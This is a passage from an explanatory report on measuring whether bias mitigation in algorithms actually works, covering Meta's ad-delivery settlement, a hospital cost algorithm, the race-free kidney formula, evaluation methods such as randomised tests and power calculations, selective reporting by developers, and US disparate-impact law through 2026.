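In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it fell below 5%. The variance for sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of 18 pairs.

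The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with the VRS switched on. This may make the system look better than it is, because it measures those advertisements against their own average. The improvement is still visible when the hair advertisement is compared with an even split instead. Its Black share went from 60–65% without the VRS to 43–44% with it, or from 10–15 points above an even split to 6–7 points below.

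The system worked less well where no court required it. When the researchers labelled the same hair advertisement as employment or credit, 55–60% of its impressions went to Black users, which is closer to the result with no correction. The test used only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied weaker standards to the categories it had added voluntarily. Meta has published no targets for those categories.

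### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, switching on the VRS also reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These are almost the same finding, because each advertisement had a fixed budget and so reached fewer people when the price rose.

The two versions of each advertisement ran to different audiences so that they would not compete with each other. Differences in competition from other advertisers could therefore explain part of the result in any one pair, though they should tend to average out over the 36 pairs. The housing label might also change delivery in ways unrelated to the VRS. The results of $20-a-day campaigns may not be typical of what a large property company would experience.

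The official measure can't detect this loss because it uses shares of impressions. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex received half the impressions, so the variance is zero if the audience is evenly split. But 99% of the people who saw the advertisement were men, and the same formula applied to people gives a variance of 0.49. Upturn (2025), a US organisation that works on technology and civil rights, uses the same example in its criticism of the system.

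Coverage has a similar weakness, since an advertisement with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political advertisements from 2024 as a stand-in for housing advertisements. The target for race lets 19% of advertisements miss the 10% threshold. If these were the largest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions. Nothing suggests that Meta chose its exceptions this way, but the targets would have allowed it. They recommend setting separate targets for small and large campaigns and having the reviewer check which ones fall short.

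The researchers also tried a simpler correction, replacing one $20 campaign with four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group than the VRS did, and more cheaply. Most advertisers couldn't do this themselves because they don't know their audience's race, and Meta doesn't let housing advertisers target by gender. Meta could do it for them using the race estimates it already makes. The researchers don't present it as a finished solution, because equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, but it shows that the gap can be narrowed without reaching fewer people.

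### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off while nobody gains. Imana and colleagues saw something like it in the hair advertisement. In four of six comparisons, both groups received less exposure with the VRS on. In a fifth, one group lost a substantial amount of exposure without a corresponding gain for the other. The settlement did not rule this out, because it did not require the total number of impressions to stay the same.

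Whether levelling down leaves people worse off in the end depends on what the advertisement offers. In an invented example, equal numbers of white and Black people are eligible to see an advertisement, and the two groups are alike except in who sees it. One version offers ten flats, all of which the landlord will let no matter who sees the advertisement. The other offers a loan to anyone who qualifies, and one viewer in 20 takes it.

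| Situation | White and Black people who see it | Flats | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 600 and 400 | 6 and 4 | 30 and 20 |
| Views move from one group to the other | 500 and 500 | 5 and 5 | 25 and 25 |
| Levelling down | 400 and 400 | 5 and 5 | 20 and 20 |
| Both groups lose | 360 and 360 | 5 and 5 | 18 and 18 |

All three corrections reduce the gap to zero, so a reviewer who looked only at shares would see no difference between them. With loans, levelling down means white people get ten fewer loans and Black people get no more than before. With flats, it gives Black tenants one more home because they face less competition, even though no additional Black person saw the advertisement.

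The drop in reach that Imana and colleagues measured is therefore a clearer harm for loans, or for training courses with places to spare, than for a single flat in a city with a housing shortage. It can still matter for flats, because people who see fewer advertisements have fewer flats to choose from. None of the published evaluations shows whether the settlement helped more Black families or more women find somewhere to live, because Guidehouse counted impressions and Imana and colleagues counted people reached.

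### After the end of court oversight

The court's oversight of Meta was due to end on 27 June 2026, and the public record doesn't show whether the VRS is still running. The Justice Department's web page on the case lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. Meta had to submit a compliance report every four months until the settlement ended, so there should have been more. They may be missing only because the department stopped updating the page, which last changed in January 2025.

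Austin promised in the post that later reports would appear on Meta's site, but the post was last updated in December 2023 and has no notice about what would follow the settlement. When the Clearinghouse recorded the court docket in November 2025, it had no entries after January 2023, so neither side had asked for an extension by then.

ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded on 10 August 2026 that a Meta help page still gave advice on rejected advertisements for employment, housing and financial products. Meta was therefore still treating these as special categories six weeks after oversight was due to end. This doesn't show that the VRS still adjusts bids, because Meta also uses the categories to restrict targeting, and has done so since 2019, before the VRS existed.

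An outsider could check whether Meta has switched off or weakened the system by repeating Imana and colleagues' experiment. If the housing label no longer changes who sees the hair advertisement, Meta has probably done one or the other. The Fair Housing Act still applies to the company, but without the settlement Meta has no agreed target to meet and no reviewer to report to.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

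A system can also harm people because its designers chose the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as additional nursing and more appointments. The software predicted each patient's costs for the coming year, assuming that expensive patients are the sickest.

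That assumption failed for Black patients. They cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

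The scores predicted cost about equally well for both races, so an auditor who checked them against actual costs would have found little wrong. The disparity appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. They estimated that ranking patients fairly by illness would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically considered from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then worked with the developer to replace cost with a measure that combined cost and health. Under the original algorithm, Black patients had more chronic illness than white patients with the same score. In a test on data from about 3.7 million patients, the new measure cut that excess by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators also wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and told it to correct the algorithm or stop using it.

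The 84% is a strong result for a change to a single target, but it measures scores, not how many more Black patients joined such programmes or whether their health improved. For patients to benefit, hospitals would have had to adopt the new version. Doctors also had a say in enrolment, so they could have offset or added to its effect, as the screeners and judges did.

### Restoring time on the transplant list

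The clearest example of people getting back something they had lost comes from a medical formula, not from machine learning. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the level of a waste product in the blood and the patient's age and sex. The result is roughly how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter per minute. A formula widely used from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

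In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same blood test result, age and sex, and the formula gives 18 before any adjustment for race. The white patient could start building up waiting time at once, but the Black patient's estimate became 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so that patient had to get sicker first. Longer waiting time gives a patient higher priority, so the delay could later keep them from getting a kidney.

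In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a formula without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the country's transplant rules, barred race-based estimates the following year. The ban stopped the formula from delaying new patients but did not restore the waiting time that Black candidates already on the list had lost. From January 2023 the network therefore required hospitals to look for those candidates and apply for the lost time on their behalf.

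By March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, averaging two years, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant, according to United Network for Organ Sharing figures reported by the Associated Press. These figures cover what happened to patients, but some of those patients would have received a kidney anyway. To estimate how many transplants the correction caused, researchers would have to compare these candidates with similar patients whose waiting time did not change.

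The correction did not increase the supply of kidneys, so other patients moved down the list, just as the six additional women hired at Elena's firm took places that would have gone to men. The network justified the change by saying that the Black candidates had been entitled to the waiting time all along. The case is unusual among attempts to correct a biased system because it gave people back what they had lost, though it came too late for patients who had died while waiting. The Meta settlement changed how the company delivered future advertisements, but the only payment was a penalty to the government, and users who had missed out on a home received nothing. The kidney correction was possible because hospitals could use old blood tests to calculate how much waiting time each patient had lost, and the network could restore that time.

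## How to show that the mitigation caused the change

To find out how many transplants the kidney correction caused, researchers would have to estimate how many the same patients would have received without it. Any claim that mitigation reduced a disparity needs a similar estimate, because the gap might have shrunk just as much under the old model.

Suppose a lender replaces its credit model on 1 January with one designed to treat women more fairly. In the previous year, the lender approved 60% of men and 50% of women. In the new year, it approves 60% of men and 55% of women, so the gap has halved. But both models approve 70% of applicants with a credit history and 30% of those without one, regardless of sex.

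| Applicants | Share with a credit history | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Men, both years | 75% | 60% |
| Women, year of the old model | 50% | 50% |
| Women, year of the new model | 62.5% | 55% |

The whole improvement comes from a change in who applied, perhaps because a competitor started advertising to women who had never borrowed. The old model would have produced the same figures.

The gap could also have shrunk because the lender moved its cut-off, because a recession led it to refuse more people of both sexes, or because loan officers who had heard about the project took more care with women's applications. Companies tend to act on bias after an unusually bad year, and whatever they do, the next year is usually more ordinary. The gap that Galdón-Clavell tracked in Barcelona shrank by 80% with no recorded intervention. Any of these causes can also work in the opposite direction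 and hide a real improvement.

### Running both models on the same applications

The easiest way to rule out most of these explanations is to keep the old model and run it on this year's applications too. If the old model would also have approved 55% of women, the new model caused none of the change. Because both models process the same applications, a shift in the applicant pool or the economy can't account for a difference between their approval rates.

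This comparison assumes that people act on the output. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied a formula that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, whether to require cash bail or release a defendant without payment. Showing judges the recommendation raised their agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points, from about 70% of cases to about three quarters. A new model could therefore change many recommendations without changing many decisions.

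The comparison also assumes that the pool of applicants stays the same, but a new procedure can change who remains in it. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same interviews for technology jobs. Shortlists based on the AI scores contained over 10 percentage points more women. The researchers also randomly assigned the 3,296 applicants to different interview formats or to no interview. Recorded interviews, in which people answer questions online without an interviewer, cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, while live online interviews cut it by 17. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. An employer who introduced recorded interviews and AI scoring together, then compared scores only on completed interviews, would leave out the women who had already given up.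 Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, suggest that the largest effects of language models on hiring may come early, through people's decisions about whether to apply.

### LinkedIn's randomised test

A randomised roll-out captures how people respond to the new model as well as what the model recommends. The lender would assign each loan officer to the old or the new model by lot, so that the officers and their applicants would otherwise differ only by chance. (Imana and colleagues' paired advertisements on Facebook likewise compared two versions of an advertisement instead of two periods.)

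*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a very large test of this kind that LinkedIn ran in 2018. A model ranks the candidates that recruiters find through LinkedIn's search tool by how likely each person is to lead to a successful hire. The mitigation re-ranked the results to match the gender mix of everyone who met the search criteria. If 40% of those people were women, the top 10 had to include at least four women and the top 25 at least ten. The software filled the list from the top. Whenever one gender was about to fall below its minimum, the software took that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it took the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that had not yet reached its maximum.

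For three weeks, LinkedIn showed re-ranked results to a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters and the original ranking to the other half. Results were representative in 33% of searches with the original ranking and 95% with the new one. LinkedIn also measured "skew", the natural logarithm of a gender's share of the top 100 divided by its share of the matching candidates. For the worse-represented gender, average skew went from −0.259, which corresponds to a top-100 share about 77% as large as its share of the matching candidates, to −0.011, or about 99% as large. The number of messages recruiters sent, and the number candidates answered positively, did not change significantly. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all its recruiters.

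The experiment clearly shows that re-ranking changed the lists, but this was almost certain in advance because the software enforced the same minimums that defined a representative result. The more informative finding is that recruiters were about as active as before. Geyik and colleagues don't report how many messages went to women or how many women got jobs, so recruiters could have scrolled past the added candidates and written to the same people as before.

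More balanced shortlists do not always lead to more balanced hiring. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, analysed nearly 800,000 applications to technology firms and found that equal shortlists did little to diversify hires when the algorithm's criteria closely matched the hiring manager's. This can happen even when the manager is unbiased. If the algorithm adds two women whom it ranks below everyone else, a manager with the same criteria will rank them last too. In simulations, the researchers got more diverse hires by shortlisting candidates whom managers were likely to overlook but who were still competitive by the managers' criteria.

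Randomisation also has limits when the two halves can affect each other. LinkedIn's recruiters all searched the same pool of candidates, so a woman who accepted a job through a recruiter with the new ranking was no longer available to the others. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a related problem. A new model in a live test often works with user data shaped by the old model, so the test can underestimate how well the new model would perform after a full launch.

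### Field experiments since 2025

Large experiments in hiring are feasible. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%. But this experiment and the one by Avery and colleagues compared AI with people rather than a biased system with a corrected one.

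*Algorithmic Bias and the Effects of Gender-Blind Wage Suggestions* (Chiplunkar, 2025) is a registry entry for a rare experiment on an actual mitigation. A job platform suggested wages to employers, using a model that was trained on past postings and took account of the employer's stated gender preference. The experiment covered 14,199 postings open only to women and randomly gave employers the usual suggestion, one based on postings for men, or none. The planned outcomes included the wage in the posting and the number and qualifications of applicants. The platform's priorities shifted after a one-month pilot in 2022, and the researchers can't collect any more data. The entry contains no results.

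Companies that run live tests often don't measure fairness. The 2025 review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* found that 54% of studies measured only performance, such as how often users clicked. Industry studies and live tests were the most likely to do so.

### Staggered roll-outs and cut-offs

If the lender can't randomise, it might install the new model at some branches in January and at the rest in July. Difference-in-differences compares how the gap changed at the two sets of branches between January and July. Suppose it fell from 10 points to 5 at the early branches and from 10 to 7 at the late ones:

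effect = (5 − 10) − (7 − 10) = −2 points

The new model then accounts for two of the five points, provided the gap would otherwise have changed by the same amount in every branch. The lender can check whether the gap changed equally across branches in earlier years, but this doesn't prove that it would have continued to. The assumption is doubtful if the lender started with its worst branches, where the gap was likely to fall anyway, or if women refused by a late branch then applied at an early one. If there were several launch dates, the lender also shouldn't use branches that already have the new model for comparison, because its effect there may still be growing.

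A threshold can also provide a comparison. A bank in Peru automatically offered loans to small businesses whose owners scored above a threshold on a psychometric test, and left the others to its loan officers. Applicants just above and just below the threshold should be much alike. Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega found that women just below it were less likely than men to take out a loan and received smaller ones, but the gap disappeared just above it. This is good evidence that automatic approval reduced the disparity in the loans people received. But it applies only to applicants near the threshold, and women with much lower scores may have gained nothing.

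### How many decisions it takes

Even a well-designed comparison needs enough decisions to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the lender wants to detect a fall in the approval gap between men and women from 10 percentage points to 5. It has to estimate four approval rates, one for each sex under each model. If each estimate is based on *n* people and the rates are near 50%, each estimate has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/*n* = 0.25/*n*. The variance of the change in the gap is the sum of these four variances, 1/*n*, so its standard error is 1/√*n*.

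For significance at the usual 5% level, the change has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% power), the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

0.05 = (1.96 + 0.84)/√*n*

*n* = (2.80/0.05)² = 56² = 3,136

The lender therefore needs roughly 3,100 decisions per group in each period, or about 12,500 in total. By the same method, detecting a 10-point gap takes only 392 decisions per group, so showing that the gap has halved takes eight times as many per group in each period.

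An employer with 200 female and 200 male applicants a year would need almost 16 years of data before the change and another 16 after it. With 500 people per group in each period, a measured 5-point fall in the gap would have a margin of error of nearly 9 points, so the true gap might have shrunk by as much as 14 points or grown by as much as 4.

The same limit applies to small groups at large companies. The lender needs about 1,650 members of a group in each period, so if the group makes up 5% of applicants, it needs about 33,000 applicants in each period. In the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, a position received 2,404 applications on average, and 3.6% of applicants reported that they were Black, which would be about 86 people per position. A vendor could measure the change separately at each position and average the results. This avoids the errors that come from pooling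 the raw numbers, but the average would not show whether the mitigation worked for a particular employer.

Running both models on the same applications requires far fewer people, because only applications that get different decisions add noise. If the decisions differ for about 10% of the applicants in each group, about 630 people per group are enough. Difference-in-differences requires more people because it estimates eight rates instead of four. The lender would need about 6,300 people per group in each period at each set of branches, and more if decisions at the same branch tend to be similar.

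### People whose outcomes nobody observes

Error rates are harder to compare than selection rates, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit models only on approved applicants systematically misstates the models' fairness for all applicants.

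The missing information can make a large difference. Suppose the lender approves 500 of 1,000 women and 450 of the 500 repay. If none of the women it rejected would have repaid, it lent to every creditworthy woman. If all of them would have, it lent to only 450 of 950 creditworthy women, or 47%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops statistical tests that work with such ranges. The ranges accurately reflect the uncertainty, but they are often too wide to show whether a gap has closed.

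Analysts can narrow the range by predicting the missing outcomes from those of similar applicants who were approved, an approach that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines. The predictions will be wrong if loan officers refused people for reasons that aren't in the records, such as an evasive answer in an interview.

Randomisation is a better solution. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that it can reveal the difference in error rates between two ways of making decisions, even though the error rate of each remains unknown. For example, the lender could randomly assign women to the old or new model, in a trial large enough to make the effect of chance negligible.

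| Per 1,000 women | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 450 | 485 |
| Approved and defaulted | 50 | 65 |
| Refused | 500 | 450 |

Both sets contain the same number of women who would repay, whatever that number is. The new model lent to 35 more of them, so it wrongly refused 35 fewer. It also made 15 more bad loans, which leaves 20 fewer mistakes overall. The lender can repeat the calculation for men. The method assumes that the choice of model affects repayment only through the decision, which would be false if the new model also set different interest rates. In the bail trial, the method showed that the formula's recommendations did not significantly improve judges' decisions.

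The lender could also approve a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, accepting some losses to learn whether they repay. If it assigns applications to loan officers at random, the more lenient officers will approve some people whom stricter officers would have refused, and the lender can see how those loans turn out. It learns nothing this way about people whom even the lenient officers refuse.

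Employers can sometimes find out how rejected applicants fare elsewhere. Avery and colleagues looked up applicants on LinkedIn after 12 months and found records for 2,646 of them. The AI scores predicted who had a job, and how senior it was, at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. But other employers' hiring may be biased too, so success elsewhere is an imperfect measure of ability.

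Some evidence of discrimination is available without the missing outcomes. If the lender approves women less often than men, and the women it approves repay more often, it is probably holding women to a higher standard. Comparing only approval rates or only repayment rates can mislead. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, proved that under a common statistical assumption at least one of the two comparisons must be right, so the conclusion is sound when they agree.

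### Passing a test by choosing it

A developer who tries many models, samples or measures and reports only the best result can appear to have reduced discrimination without doing so. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true gap of 10 points, and the developer tests each on a different random sample with about 550 people per group. The measured gaps will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the smallest will average about 4.4 points. The developer could announce that this version had more than halved the gap, but a new sample would probably show about 10 points.

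Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, demonstrated the problem on real data and named it after p-hacking, the practice of repeating an analysis until something is statistically significant. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage records, using software meant to equalise selection rates for women and men, and repeated this with ten random divisions of the records into training and test data. The table shows each model type's gap in selection rates, both averaged over the ten divisions and in the division where logistic regression's gap was smallest.

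| Model type | Average gap | Gap in the chosen division |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% |
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% |

The type of model that was worst on average looked best in that division. A careless developer who made only one division could choose that type in good faith, and a dishonest developer could search for the division that made it look good.

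The measured gap also depends on where the test data come from. When Black and colleagues trained and tested models on records from Boston's Suffolk County, logistic regression had a gap of 8.69%, compared with 30.63% on records from a more rural part of the region. The model with the smallest gap also changed, from the random forest in Suffolk County to the support vector machine in the rural area.

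Developers can also report the fairness measures that a model passes and suppress the others. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes this practice and cites Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as the most famous case. That example is debatable, because equal precision and equal false positive rates were incompatible in those data and Northpointe had a reason to prefer equal precision. A developer who states the measure and the reason for choosing it before seeing any results avoids suspicion of selective reporting.

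### Safeguards against selective testing

Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their tests in advance and keep a record of every analysis they run. The plan should name the measure, the groups, the period and the size of change that would count as success. Chiplunkar's team registered its plan after the experiment, so the plan can't show that the team chose its outcomes before seeing the data. Even a plan registered in advance is less convincing when the data already exist, because the developer may have looked at them.

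Some evaluation choices, such as how to treat incomplete applications, have no single right answer. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) propose scoring a model under many reasonable combinations of these choices. If the gap shrinks under nearly all of them, the result doesn't depend on having picked a favorable combination.

The final test should use data that played no part in building or choosing the model. Black and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep their own test sets secret, much as they keep the details of stress tests from banks. But a developer who can submit many models and see each score will gradually fit them to the hidden data, so the regulator would also have to replace the data regularly.

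The test should also cover groups the mitigation was not designed for. LinkedIn's deployed system balanced only gender, and the published results don't show what happened to older candidates or to women of different races. In Amsterdam, correcting for nationality widened a gap that affected full-time parents and that the city had not examined.

Finally, someone other than the vendor should be able to run the tests and publish the results. Pymetrics agreed with Bommasani and colleagues that it could not edit, restrict or veto their research, so they could publish adverse impact that did not show in the company's pooled figures. Their access ended in December 2025, and non-disclosure agreements cover the proprietary information, so anyone checking their findings would need a new agreement with the company.

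## What United States law asks a company to show

US courts ask whether a company discriminated, not whether its bias mitigation worked, so a before-and-after comparison helps the company only if it bears on whether there was discrimination. A lender can still be breaking the law after halving a disparity, and some lenders may be able to justify a wide one.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

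Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both kinds of discrimination at work when they are based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate federal statutes cover age discrimination at work, and discrimination in credit and housing.

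The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also covered the consequences of a practice. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

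A Title VII claim of this kind has three steps. Suppose Elena had applied in the United States to an employer whose cut-off let through 4% of women and 8% of men.

1. Elena must show that a particular practice, here the scoring and cut-off, caused the disparity. If she can show that the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis, the statute lets her challenge the process as a whole. That could help when a model combines hundreds of features.
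2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for instance with evidence that people who score higher do the job better.
3. If the employer succeeds, Elena can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. She might propose the same model retrained to ignore career breaks.

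The last step gives companies a reason to look for such alternatives before anyone sues, but it doesn't impose a general duty to adopt the model with the smallest gap.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule applies only to the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

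The guidelines are not a statute, and they allow exceptions. A larger gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on very few people, and a smaller one can count if it is statistically and practically significant. If an employer hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. If it hires 50% of 50,000 men and 45% of 50,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

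A practice can therefore be unlawful with a ratio above 0.8 or lawful with a ratio below it. A vendor that reports only that its tool passes the four-fifths rule leaves out whether the scores predict performance and whether a better model was available.

### The search for an alternative at Upstart

The most detailed public account of a search for less discriminatory models is about Upstart, a US lending platform. Its model uses unconventional data, including borrowers' education, to help decide who gets a loan and what it costs. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that graduates of minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have the law firm Relman Colfax serve as independent monitor. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also required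 Upstart to test its model for adverse impact and research less discriminatory versions.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of four reports. Relman Colfax, the monitor, found no quantitative evidence that any single variable was a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age, but it did find significant disparities in approvals for Black applicants. It measured these disparities without adjusting for creditworthiness and stressed that they did not establish a violation by themselves, though its method required a search for alternatives once they were found.

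The monitor set the threshold for a search at an impact ratio of 0.90, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. It then varied the settings used in training and tried different combinations of variables. It would recommend an alternative only under these conditions:

- The model performed no more than trivially worse than the existing one and passed the usual validation checks.
- It created no new significant disparity for another protected group and did not significantly worsen an existing one.
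- It did not become meaningfully less accurate for another group.

One candidate would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants and was probably viable, although the monitor had not checked it against the last condition. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended applying the method to later versions instead of adopting that candidate.

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative may lose. In an invented example, the existing model scores 80.0 on a measure of accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 79.0 to 81.0, and an alternative scores 79.4. The monitor would presume the alternative good enough because its score falls within that range. Upstart measured the difference between the two models and the uncertainty in that difference. If the difference is 0.6 points, give or take 0.2, the alternative is reliably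 less accurate, and Upstart would reject it.

Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate than another, but, as the monitor pointed out, a reliable difference may be too small to matter. The monitor's range also has a weakness if it reflects sampling error, because it then shrinks as the test data grow. A lender with more data could reject an alternative that one with less data would have to accept, even if the financial loss were the same.

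Relman Colfax also describes an approach that avoids this problem. Some lenders let a model's performance drop by, say, 5% after development before they rebuild it. Such a lender would find it hard to argue that a smaller drop is unacceptable when it comes from reducing a disparity.

Upstart replied that its business depends on unusually accurate predictions, because the banks and investors who supply the money are sensitive to small errors. The monitor's own tests gave mixed results. An alternative model performed almost identically to the existing one at predicting default alone, but Upstart's measure also covers early repayment. The monitor conceded that a court might require an alternative to be equally accurate, but warned that companies would then rarely adopt one, because developers have already tuned the existing model for the measure used in the comparison.

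Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations. It also developed its own search method, based on adversarial training, but planned to use it mainly when the impact ratio fell below 0.80. Upstart announced that its approach could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate this claim. The monitorship improved the company's testing procedures but did not independently confirm that the approval gap had shrunk.

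### What states and cities accept as evidence

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't cover age or disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio.

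For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. This can miss a disparity at the employer's real cut-off. If half the women and half the men in Elena's pool scored above the median, the ratio would be 1, even though men were twice as likely as women to reach the cut-off of 4.0.

Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review reported that city officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. An audit published under this law is useful mainly for its numbers. An employer without a published audit may simply have decided that the law didn't apply to it.

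In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. Two of the allegations were that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires written controls, regular fair-lending tests and reports to the state. Unlike the Meta settlement, it sets no numerical target for the disparity.

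California comes closest to treating mitigation itself as evidence. Under rules in force since October 2025, a court deciding an employment claim can consider whether the company tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, the results, and how the company responded. An employer that found a gap and ignored it could therefore have a weaker case than its test results alone suggest. New Jersey's December 2025 rules explain how disparate impact works under state law, including for automated tools.

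Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. An employer there can't escape liability by blaming its vendor's software. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would require developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but lawmakers postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

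### The federal government turns against disparate impact

Federal policy moved the other way in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.

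In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on 21 July. When the bureau proposed it, it argued that the Act's wording doesn't cover disparate impact. The old regulation had relied on the Act's legislative history, which indicated that Congress wanted a test like the one in *Griggs*.

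The most far-reaching argument concerns employment. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. In this opinion, written for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional.

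The office reasons that the Constitution forbids the government from discriminating by race or pushing others to do so. It argues that almost any hiring practice affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear liability for effects alone will watch the racial results and adjust their decisions to improve them. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that the city had committed disparate treatment because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a claim.

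To avoid this pressure, the Office of Legal Counsel would treat disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. It would change each step of a case:

- **Cause:** the plaintiff must show, from the first court filing onwards, that the specific practice produced the disparity.
- **Justification:** the employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless there is no plausible connection to the job.
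- **Alternatives:** the plaintiff must prove that another practice would work equally well, including on cost. A reasonable dispute about this goes in the employer's favour.

If courts applied the same standard to lending, Upstart would very probably have won its argument with the monitor.

Civil rights lawyers reject both the opinion's reasoning and its authority. In *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026), the National Women's Law Center (NWLC) argues that the law has never punished disparities alone, because an employer always has the chance to justify its practice. It also argues that the Office of Legal Counsel took part of its framework from a voting-rights case that has no bearing on employment, and that only Congress or the courts can change the law. NWLC notes that in March 2026 a federal court rejected another of the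 office's opinions, on the funding of the consumer bureau.

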